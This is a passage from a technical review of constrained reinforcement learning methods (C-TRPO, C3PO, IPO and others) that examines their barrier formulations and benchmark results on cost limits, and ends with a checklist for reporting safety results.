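| Generator | Exact distance | Surrogate distance | Surrogate at the limit (u = 1) |
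|---|---|---|---|
| −log x | u/(1 − u) + log(1 − u) | −u − log(1 − u) | infinite |
| x log x | s × (−u − log(1 − u)) | s × (u + (1 − u) log(1 − u)) | s |

Both exact distances are infinite at the limit, as the theory requires, and so is the −log x surrogate. The x log x surrogate only reaches s, the remaining slack. With a slack of 0.005, β = 1 and a trust-region radius of 0.01, an agent can move all the way to the limit using half the radius, which leaves the other half for changing its action probabilities. Beyond the limit, this surrogate is infinite only because x log x is undefined for negative x. At small slack, it amounts to CPO's rule, which accepts any policy whose predicted cost is within the limit.

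The next table gives the largest share of the constraint slack that an update can use if the barrier term takes up the whole trust-region radius, with β = 1 and δ = 0.01.

| Slack | −log x | x log x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 6% |
| 1 | 13% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 41% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 81% |
| 0.01 or less | 13% | 100% |

With −log x, a step can use the same share of the slack however much is left. With x log x, the barrier gets weaker relative to the remaining slack as the agent approaches the limit. In the risky-action problem at x = 0.19, the slack is 0.01, and the quadratic approximation with x log x gives a step of 0.0137, which would cross the limit. The algorithm then shortens the step until the surrogate distance is at most δ. If it cuts the step by a fifth each time, it accepts a step of 0.0088, which uses 88% of the slack. With −log x, the accepted step uses 11%. Neither step breaks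 the limit, because the predicted cost is exact in this problem, but an error of 0.0013 in the cost would be enough for the x log x step to break it.

Unlike the −log x barrier, the x log x barrier also depends on the units of cost, because its distance is proportional to s. A budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step. If cost is measured per step, the slack is never above 0.025, and an update could use three quarters of it or more. If cost is measured per episode, the same barrier with the same β would be strict almost everywhere.

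Milosevic and colleagues used x log x with β = 1 in all their benchmark runs because it performed better. This is plausible, since a barrier that weakens near the cost limit leaves less of the budget unused, and when the slack estimate is off by several units, the barrier's exact shape at a slack of 0.01 hardly affects training. But those experiments tested a version whose distance is finite at the cost limit, so they are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear. The paper's proof that C-TRPO turns into CPO as β goes to zero also assumes that the surrogate is infinite at the cost limit. The result still holds for x log x, because the proof only needs the distance to be finite for every policy inside the limit.

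### C3PO's cap on the share of slack

C-TRPO inherits TRPO's expensive update, which has to solve a linear system involving H and then search for an acceptable step length. In C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues approximate the same idea with a term added to PPO's loss. They begin by separating the two parts of the distance, so that each has its own limit:

−u − log(1 − u) ≤ δ_B and D_KL ≤ δ_KL.

The barrier part here is the −log x surrogate. It depends only on u, and it rises steadily as u goes from 0 to 1. Requiring it to stay below δ_B is therefore the same as requiring u to stay below some fixed number w, or

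Δ ≤ w × s.

To find w, set −w − log(1 − w) equal to δ_B. Rearranging gives

(w − 1) e^(w − 1) = −e^(−1 − δ_B),

and the solution is w = 1 + W(−e^(−1 − δ_B)), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of y eʸ. The important point is that s does not appear in it. A curved barrier that is infinite at the limit has become a straight cap on how much of its slack the agent may use in one update, and the designer can set w directly and forget about δ_B.

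The experiments used w = 0.05, which corresponds to δ_B = 0.0013. If the agent obeys the cap and its predictions are right, its slack shrinks by at most 5% per update. At that maximum rate, the slack halves in about 14 updates (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49) and falls to a tenth in about 45. LB-SGD's rule, which lets each update use up to half the slack, corresponds to w = 0.5.

The cap matches the barrier only for updates that raise the cost. Unlike the barrier distance, the cap does not restrict updates that lower the cost, so a C3PO agent close to the limit can move away from it as fast as PPO allows.

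### The loss, and what happens outside the limit

C3PO enforces the cap with an exterior penalty. Each round it minimizes PPO's loss plus

κ × max{ 0, Δ_clip − min(s, w s) }.

Δ_clip is the predicted rise in cost with PPO's clip applied. For each recorded action, it uses the larger of ρ A_C and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_C, so it tends to overestimate the cost.

When the slack s is positive, min(s, w s) is w s, and the penalty begins once the update has used a fraction w of the slack. When the policy breaks the limit, s is negative and min(s, w s) is s, so the penalty covers the whole predicted violation until the policy returns to the limit. The reward stays in the loss throughout, so C3PO needs neither a safe starting policy nor a separate recovery phase.

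Setting w = 1 makes δ_B infinite, which removes the barrier and leaves exactly the loss of P3O, the exterior penalty method from Zhang, Shen and colleagues. P3O keeps its penalty at the limit, while C3PO places it a twentieth of the way from the current cost to the limit and moves it after every update.

As with any finite penalty, κ has to be large enough. In each update, it must exceed the Lagrange multiplier of the cap, which is the reward the agent could gain in that update from one more unit of permitted cost. The paper's main text also allows κ to equal the multiplier, but the proof in its appendix requires κ to be strictly larger. Equality isn't enough in the risky-action problem, for example, because with κ = 1 the extra reward beyond the cap and the penalty for passing it cancel, so the objective is the same whether the agent stops at the cap or goes far past it. Like the proof of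 IPO's bound, the appendix proof needs a concave reward and a convex cost, which a neural network doesn't provide.

Milosevic and colleagues set κ to 30 with a linear schedule. The cap does not hold whenever the scheduled κ is below the multiplier. They accept this because they aim for safe convergence, but a designer who needs safe exploration should keep κ high from the start.

The cap also requires Δ and s to be in the same units. If s is a total over the episode and Δ_clip is a plain average of cost advantages, the average must first be divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, leaving out this factor makes the cap 100 times looser, so an update that seems to use 5% of the slack may use 500% of it.

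### What the cap does with a noisy slack

C3PO's cap can make the cost settle below the limit, a useful side effect that the paper does not discuss. In the earlier example, the budget is 25 and each cost estimate has a standard error of 3.35. Suppose the reward always favours more cost, each update uses its full cap, and an update whose batch looks over budget lowers the cost by the whole apparent violation. The average change in cost is then zero where 5% of the average apparent slack equals the average apparent violation. That point is about 1.2 standard errors inside the limit, so the cost settles near 21.

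Under the same assumptions, P3O corrects the full estimated gap between a policy's cost and the limit, whether the cost is above or below it, so its policies scatter evenly around the limit and half of them exceed it.

C3PO's margin comes from taking small steps toward the constraint limit and full steps back from it. This margin widens as the estimates get noisier, while IPO's margin of 1/(t λ*) does not. In practice, PPO's clip often stops the agent from correcting a violation in a single update, which makes C3PO's margin smaller. Biased estimates are also a problem, because the calculation assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low.

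### Whether the path affects the final reward

Milosevic and colleagues claim that following the central path in C3PO improves the final reward as well as safety, whereas many researchers expect constraints during training to lower the reward. In the linear program over state-action frequencies, every sound method reaches the same reward, whatever path it takes, because there are no local optima. With a neural network, an agent that reaches the curved constraint boundary early may get stuck at a poor policy there, whereas one that stays inside longer can still move in any direction and reaches the boundary closer to the best point.

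The argument is reasonable, but the paper's evidence does not test it in isolation. C3PO earned more reward in aggregate than earlier PPO-style penalty methods. However, the training curves that show the effect most clearly are captioned "hand-picked", and C3PO finished over the cost limit on two of the eight tasks, where its extra reward may come from extra cost. The comparison with P3O should be the most informative because the two losses differ only in w, but the P3O runs used its designers' recommended settings, so the difference in reward could also come from κ or its schedule.

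A better test would train C3PO with several values of w from 0.05 to 1, using the same κ schedule, network and seeds. If the central path is what matters, the final reward should fall as w rises among runs that end at the same cost.

It would also help to separate the effect of approaching the limit slowly from the effect of the barrier. A Lagrangian agent whose budget starts low and rises gradually to 25 would approach slowly from inside the limit, without a barrier. If it matched C3PO, the benefit would come from reaching the limit late, and a designer could get it from any constrained method by scheduling the budget. A third experiment could train two copies of one early policy, one quickly to the limit and the other slowly, and then continue both with identical settings. A persistent difference in reward would show that the quickly trained copy had reached a worse part of the surface,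 and had not just learned less by the time of the comparison.

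## Checking whether the agent stayed within its budget

Whether C-TRPO, C3PO or IPO keeps an agent within its budget depends partly on how the experimenter measures it. A training run produces hundreds of policies, each policy produces many episodes, and the experimenter usually repeats the run with several random seeds, so any single number leaves out most of the results.

### What each measure leaves out

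Final cost is the expected cost of the last policy, or an average over the last part of training. Cost regret, which Milosevic and colleagues use to evaluate C-TRPO, is the sum of the overshoot max(0, J_C − d) over all training iterations. An experimenter can also report the share of iterations in which the policy was over budget, the share of individual episodes that cost more than the budget, or the result from the worst seed.

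The table shows the first four measures for four invented agents. Each trains for 500 iterations with a budget of 25, and the cost of a single episode is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15.

| Expected cost during training | Final cost | Cost regret | Iterations over budget | Episodes above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 throughout | 24 | 0 | 0% | 47% |
| Alternates between 33 and 15 | 15 | 2,000 | 50% | 48% |
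| 75 for 40 iterations, then 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 8% | 42% |
| 26 throughout | 26 | 500 | 100% | 53% |

If we check only the final cost, the agent that stays at 26 is the only one that fails, although two of the others have four times its regret. Averaging the cost over the end of training does not help, because the agent that alternates between 33 and 15 averages 24 and passes.

Cost regret detects that agent's violations, since unused budget in one iteration cannot offset an overshoot in another. But it is 2,000 both for many moderate violations and for a short period at three times the budget. It also grows with the number of iterations, so halving the batch size over the same 10 million steps roughly doubles the regret for the same behaviour. With several constraints, the formula adds overshoots that may be in different units.

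The share of iterations over budget doesn't measure the size of the violation. An agent with a budget of 25 and a cost of 26 in every iteration gets the worst possible score for exceeding its budget by 4%.

The last column shows that nearly half of the episodes cost more than 25 for the agent with a mean cost of 24, even though it satisfies its constraint in every iteration. The algorithm has not failed, because a CMDP limits only the average cost. To bring the share down to 5% with the same spread, the mean would have to be about 0.3. The share also doesn't measure how far episodes exceed the budget. An agent whose cost is 0 in 97% of episodes and 800 in the rest also has a mean of 24, but only 3% of its episodes exceed the budget.

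The full distribution of episode costs would show both problems. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots it for four algorithms on four tasks, with a dashed line at the cost limit. P3O has a smaller share of its distribution above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian, at slightly lower reward. The same is true of PCPO, the projection-based variant of CPO, compared with CPO. However, the plot omits data points beyond three standard deviations, and the highest-cost episodes are the most likely to be omitted.

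Even a complete list of episode costs shows a violation only after it has happened. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, argue that expected cost reflects safety only in aggregate. They distinguish states that are safe now from states in which the current policy will stay safe. For example, a car may not have hit a wall yet but be moving too fast to stop in time. They instead learn a risk score for each state. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, the exact score is zero if and only if the policy will never violate a constraint from that state onwards. This test is stricter than any measure in the table and doesn't need a budget.

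### Noise and missing seeds

The table assumes that each policy's expected cost is known. A training log contains only batch averages, and their noise makes a compliant agent look worse than it is. As in the earlier example, the agent that stays at 24 appears to be over budget in 38% of iterations if each has 20 episodes. Its measured regret is about 0.9 per iteration, or 450 over the run, although its true regret is zero. If episode costs vary this much, a difference of a few hundred between two reported regrets may therefore come from noise alone.

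Averaging over seeds can hide runs that exceed the budget. Benchmarks often report an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. The main comparison in the C-TRPO paper pools 40 runs per method, five seeds on each of eight tasks, so the average leaves out the ten runs with the highest cost.

The paper's appendix has enough detail to find some of these runs. On Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian has an interquartile mean cost of 13.7, well within the limit of 25, but its confidence interval extends to 40.2. Milosevic and colleagues compute their intervals by bootstrapping, which recomputes the mean on random redraws of the same seeds. That mean can't exceed the highest cost among the seeds, so at least one of the five agents must have finished with a cost of 40 or more.

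Five seeds are also too few to show that a method is reliable. If one run in ten ends over budget, five runs will all end within budget 59% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 runs that all end within budget.

### IPO in the C-TRPO benchmark

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Four tasks reward a simulated robot for the distance it travels and penalize high speed. The other four are navigation tasks that penalize entering unsafe states. Each method trained for 10 million steps on each task with five seeds.

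The table gives reward and final cost for IPO, P3O (the exterior penalty), CPO and three Lagrangian methods. CPPO-PID is the Lagrangian method that uses Stooke and colleagues' controller. The table leaves out Humanoid, where P3O, CPO and all three Lagrangian methods finished under the limit.

| Task | IPO | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2962 / 28.3 | 3122 / 21.2 | 3107 / 25.1 | 3211 / 28.9 | 3002 / 20.8 | 3205 / 26.2 |
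| HalfCheetah | 2811 / 27.4 | 3020 / 27.0 | 2824 / 23.1 | 3034 / 23.2 | 2879 / 25.0 | 3036 / 26.5 |
| Hopper | 1535 / 24.9 | 1634 / 14.6 | 1696 / 25.7 | 240 / 38.8 | 701 / 13.7 | 1658 / 18.6 |
| CarButton | −0.5 / 38.5 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 1.1 / 33.5 | 0.3 / 39.2 | 0.0 / 24.4 | −1.2 / 23.8 |
| PointGoal | 6.6 / 25.6 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 20.4 / 28.2 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 18.5 / 28.4 | 6.1 / 21.8 |
| RacecarCircle | 1.5 / 24.6 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 29.8 / 23.1 | 30.9 / 31.7 | 34.6 / 20.6 | 8.1 / 33.3 |
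| PointPush | 0.6 / 23.7 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 0.7 / 28.9 | 0.6 / 18.2 | 2.7 / 13.7 | 1.0 / 22.8 |

IPO finished above the limit on four of these seven tasks. On the other three, its average cost was just under 25, but the upper ends of the confidence intervals were 26.9 on Hopper, 27.6 on PointPush and 34.5 on RacecarCircle. By the argument above, at least one seed finished over the limit on each of them. CPO also earned about 20 times as much reward as IPO on RacecarCircle and about 3 times as much on PointGoal.

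The next table gives the cost regret on all eight tasks, and includes C-TRPO.

| Task | IPO | C-TRPO | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1548 | 244 | 11 | 1324 | 1768 | 2774 | 1417 |
| HalfCheetah | 2351 | 105 | 228 | 1142 | 3340 | 2547 | 2094 |
| Humanoid | 580 | 186 | 0 | 117 | 1299 | 1110 | 914 |
| Hopper | 3958 | 1056 | 14 | 3568 | 5910 | 6076 | 3650 |
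| CarButton | 6571 | 6300 | 12134 | 6067 | 22554 | 10343 | 3256 |
| PointGoal | 3496 | 2460 | 1215 | 2532 | 5136 | 4095 | 2234 |
| RacecarCircle | 5927 | 1466 | 1368 | 2247 | 6322 | 4890 | 2574 |
| PointPush | 2464 | 2626 | 832 | 2701 | 3465 | 2828 | 1981 |

IPO had less regret than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, which supports using a barrier over an ordinary learned multiplier. But the Lagrangian method with the better controller had less regret than IPO on seven of eight tasks, and so did P3O, which has no barrier. Milosevic and colleagues say that P3O gives up reward to get low regret, because it finishes far below the cost limit. That is true on RacecarCircle and PointGoal, but on Ant and HalfCheetah P3O got more reward than both C-TRPO and IPO.

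C-TRPO did well on the speed-limit tasks, with less than a fifth of CPO's regret on Ant and less than a tenth on HalfCheetah. On CarButton, PointGoal and PointPush, its regret was within 4% of CPO's, and it finished over the limit on all three, with costs of 36.8, 29.6 and 27.1. The paper's main comparison still puts C-TRPO in the "probably safe" group because it averages cost over all the tasks before grouping the algorithms.

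The paper also suggests that C-TRPO's regret might grow more and more slowly as training continues, because violations shrink in most environments. This cannot happen on CarButton while the policy's cost stays at 36.8, because each further iteration would add 11.8 to the regret.

### C3PO's results

The C3PO paper uses the same eight tasks, five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. For each task, Milosevic and colleagues mark the highest reward among the methods that finished under the limit. This is a good rule because a method can't come out ahead by exceeding the limit to get more reward. C3PO finished under the limit on six tasks. The table shows the two where it did not, with plain PPO for comparison.

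| Method | CarButton, reward / cost | PointGoal, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| C3PO | 2.3 / 53.4 | 23.8 / 37.9 |
| C-TRPO | 1.1 / 34.0 | 19.3 / 23.3 |
| CPO | 1.1 / 33.5 | 20.4 / 28.2 |
| P3O | 0.2 / 40.9 | 5.7 / 17.1 |
| P2BPO | 6.1 / 125 | 25.9 / 39.6 |
| PPO, no constraint | 18.2 / 378 | 26.6 / 50.7 |

On PointGoal, C3PO earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained agent and exceeded the cost limit by about half. On these two tasks, it achieved neither the "strict feasibility during training" nor the reliable feasibility at convergence promised in the paper's introduction. The results table does not give cost regret, so the evidence on training violations comes from the plotted curves.

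P2BPO, the method with a softened penalty, finished over the cost limit on five of the eight tasks. The P2BPO paper reported costs of 24 on CarButton and 27 on PointGoal. Milosevic and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the missing penalty coefficient, which fits the earlier finding that P2BPO's weight on cost can never reach 1.

The two papers by Milosevic and colleagues don't provide independent evidence about the older methods. The final costs of CPO, P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID are identical in both to one decimal place, so the later paper almost certainly reuses the earlier runs. C-TRPO's final cost on PointGoal, however, was 29.6 in its own paper, 23.3 in the C3PO paper and 24.8 in *CSPO*, so whether it appears to meet the limit on that task depends on which paper one reads.

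### CSPO's comparison in 2026

*CSPO*, run by a different team, is the most recent of these comparisons to include IPO. It covers nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, and final cost is the interquartile mean over the last 100 rounds of training. The table gives reward and cost for IPO, C-TRPO, the exterior-penalty method EPO, and CSPO itself, a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that applies only when the policy is over the limit.

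| Task | IPO | C-TRPO | EPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3124 / 26.6 | 3043 / 18.0 | 2755 / 13.9 | 3232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6270 / 30.4 | 5451 / 15.9 | 5746 / 13.1 | 6497 / 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1826 / 23.8 | 2749 / 15.3 | 2102 / 10.9 | 2008 / 15.5 |
| Hopper | 186 / 27.1 | 1597 / 23.2 | 1340 / 12.1 | 1692 / 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 45 / 25.6 | 68 / 16.5 | 42 / 19.2 | 91 / 4.8 |
| CarButton | 1.1 / 34.7 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 0.1 / 24.2 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
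| CarGoal | 27.4 / 27.1 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.9 / 28.6 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 6.4 / 24.3 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 23.4 / 27.5 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 20.2 / 24.6 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

IPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on eight of the nine tasks. On six of those eight, the whole confidence interval for its cost lies above 25, so unlucky seeds do not explain the failures. CSPO finished under the limit on all nine tasks and EPO on eight, and neither has a barrier inside the limit. C-TRPO, which has such a barrier, exceeded the limit on three navigation tasks.

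IPO's reward differs widely between the two benchmarks. On Hopper it was 1535 in the C-TRPO benchmark and 186 here, and on PointGoal it was 6.6 there and 23.4 here. The most likely reason is a different implementation or a different value of t, which Liu and colleagues originally tuned for each task. *CSPO* sets its own extra parameter to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. Even so, IPO exceeded the limit on Ant, CarButton and PointGoal in both benchmarks, which cannot happen for any value of t in the exact theory.

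*CSPO* adds measures of what happens after a violation. Time to safety is the number of epochs, or training rounds, until the cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it. Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit, counted only after the first 30% of training.

On Ant, these measures distinguish CSPO from PPO-Lagrangian, although their final costs were nearly the same, at 24.5 and 24.3. Each had about 122 violations. This figure must count epochs over the limit rather than separate violations, because 122 violations at PPO-Lagrangian's average of 14 epochs each would not fit into OmniSafe's default run of 500 epochs. CSPO took 5 epochs on average to recover, so it had roughly 24 short violations, while PPO-Lagrangian had roughly 9 long ones. Both agents were over the limit for about a third of the epochs that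 counted, yet both pass on final cost.

Part of that third may be sampling noise, because an agent whose expected cost is just under its limit will appear over budget in nearly half of its batches even if its policy doesn't change. Time to safety also doesn't measure how far over the limit the agent went, and reward preservation means little on a task such as CarButton, where the reward is close to zero. The measures exclude the first 30% of training, when an agent with a bad starting policy does most of its damage. The recovery table covers CSPO and five methods that adjust a multiplier, so it has no figures for IPO or C-TRPO.

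The robot tests by Kim and colleagues and by the CSAC-LB team, described earlier, have not settled the question either. Each team tested its own method, so the tests are not independent, and the policies were trained in simulation, so the tests did not measure cost during training on hardware.

### Why the agents went over

A bad starting policy cannot explain IPO's violations on the speed-limit tasks. Every method starts from an untrained network, and cost regret counts every iteration from the first. P3O's regret was 0 on Humanoid, 11 on Ant and 14 on Hopper, so untrained agents on those tasks start within the budget or very close to it. IPO's regret on the same tasks was 580, 1548 and 3958. Almost all of it must come from training that took the policy from within the budget to over it, which a barrier is supposed to prevent.

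The starting policy may matter more on the navigation tasks. No method had a regret below 832 on any of them. In the experiments of As and colleagues, CPO and a Lagrangian agent started such tasks over budget. Experimenters could settle this by publishing the cost of the first policy.

Much of CPO's trouble on the speed-limit tasks comes from taking steps that are too long. C-TRPO, whose barrier shortens such steps, cut CPO's regret by 82% on Ant, 91% on HalfCheetah and 70% on Hopper. Some of this reduction comes from C-TRPO's recovery rule, but in the ablation described earlier, most of it came from the barrier. On Humanoid, CPO had slightly less regret, but both numbers are small enough to be noise.

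That advantage disappears on three of the four navigation tasks, and noisy cost estimates are the most plausible reason. Speed changes smoothly with the policy, but collisions are discrete events, and a batch may contain few of them. Taking a shorter step does not help if the agent's estimate of the slack is wrong. One test would be to rerun C-TRPO and CPO on PointGoal with a batch ten times larger and see whether a gap appears between them.

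IPO's overshoot looks more like the result of a penalty that is too weak. If the C-TRPO benchmark used 20,000 steps per iteration, each run had 500 iterations. IPO's regret on Ant then averages 3.1 per iteration, close to its final overshoot of 3.3. On CarButton the average is 13.1 and the final overshoot is 13.5. If the agents had crossed the limit only in occasional bursts, the average and final values would differ, so the agents probably settled above the limit. A barrier with a capped weight can cause this, as in the earlier OmniSafe example.

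C3PO's final cost on PointGoal is 37.9 with an uncertainty of only 1.7. Results vary little across seeds, so the overshoot is systematic. The penalty coefficient κ may have been too low for that task, or the cost critic may consistently underestimate costs. On CarButton the uncertainty is 22.3, so chance probably plays a larger part.

### The defence that only the final policy matters

Milosevic and colleagues would object to part of this, because they built C3PO for safe convergence and a simulated robot that exceeds its speed limit for a million steps harms nobody. Anyone who trains entirely in simulation can therefore ignore cost regret, which changes how the methods rank. For example, CPPO-PID has a cost regret of 3256 on CarButton but finishes training with a cost of 23.8.

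The defence does not apply to the final costs, though. IPO ended over the limit on eight of nine tasks in *CSPO*, C3PO on two of eight, and C-TRPO on two or three tasks in each of the three benchmarks, so all three methods failed to converge safely on some tasks.

They are also fairly easy to repair when only the final policy matters. The designer can save policies throughout training, test each on new episodes, and deploy the best that passes. The chosen policy needs a second test on fresh episodes, because picking the best of many noisy results favours policies that scored well by chance. A test of 900 episodes, which gave a standard error of 0.5 in the earlier example, takes 900,000 steps, or 9% of a 10-million-step run. The designer can also train with a lower limit. In *CSPO*, IPO exceeded the limit of 25 by less than 4 on six tasks, so a training limit of 20 might have been enough for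 those.

Once a designer sets the training limit to 20 to get a cost of 25, however, the limit has become a tuning parameter. Wagner and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint. They accept a positive limit for a resource such as a drone's battery, but argue that using one for catastrophic events confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting, because no positive number of collisions with a person is acceptable. They aim for a cost of zero, which rules out a log barrier.

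None of these benchmarks shows that a barrier kept a neural policy within its budget during exploration. The best evidence for safe exploration comes from LB-SGD's small grid-world test and from agents that plan inside a learned model, both described earlier. The benchmarks do support the weaker claim that a barrier in the trust region reduces violations on tasks where the cost changes smoothly.

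### A checklist for reading or reporting results

1. Say whether the claim is about every policy during training or only the final one.
2. Say what the budget allows in ordinary terms, such as seconds over the speed limit, and whether the cost is discounted.
3. Measure the final policy's cost on new episodes and give the number of episodes and the standard error. Treat a cost within two standard errors of the limit as undecided.
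4. For training, give the cost regret divided by the number of iterations, the share of iterations over budget and the largest overshoot. Count from the first iteration.
5. Give the share of episodes over budget and the average cost of the worst 5%, without removing outliers.
6. Show every seed on every task before averaging across tasks.
7. Give the starting policy's cost. State what the code does when the slack is negative, the cap on the penalty weight, and how often the cap applied.
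8. Count the tuning runs for each method, including the baselines. If the claim is about safe exploration, include their violations.
9. Compare rewards only between methods with similar final costs, and include a Lagrangian agent trained with a lower budget.
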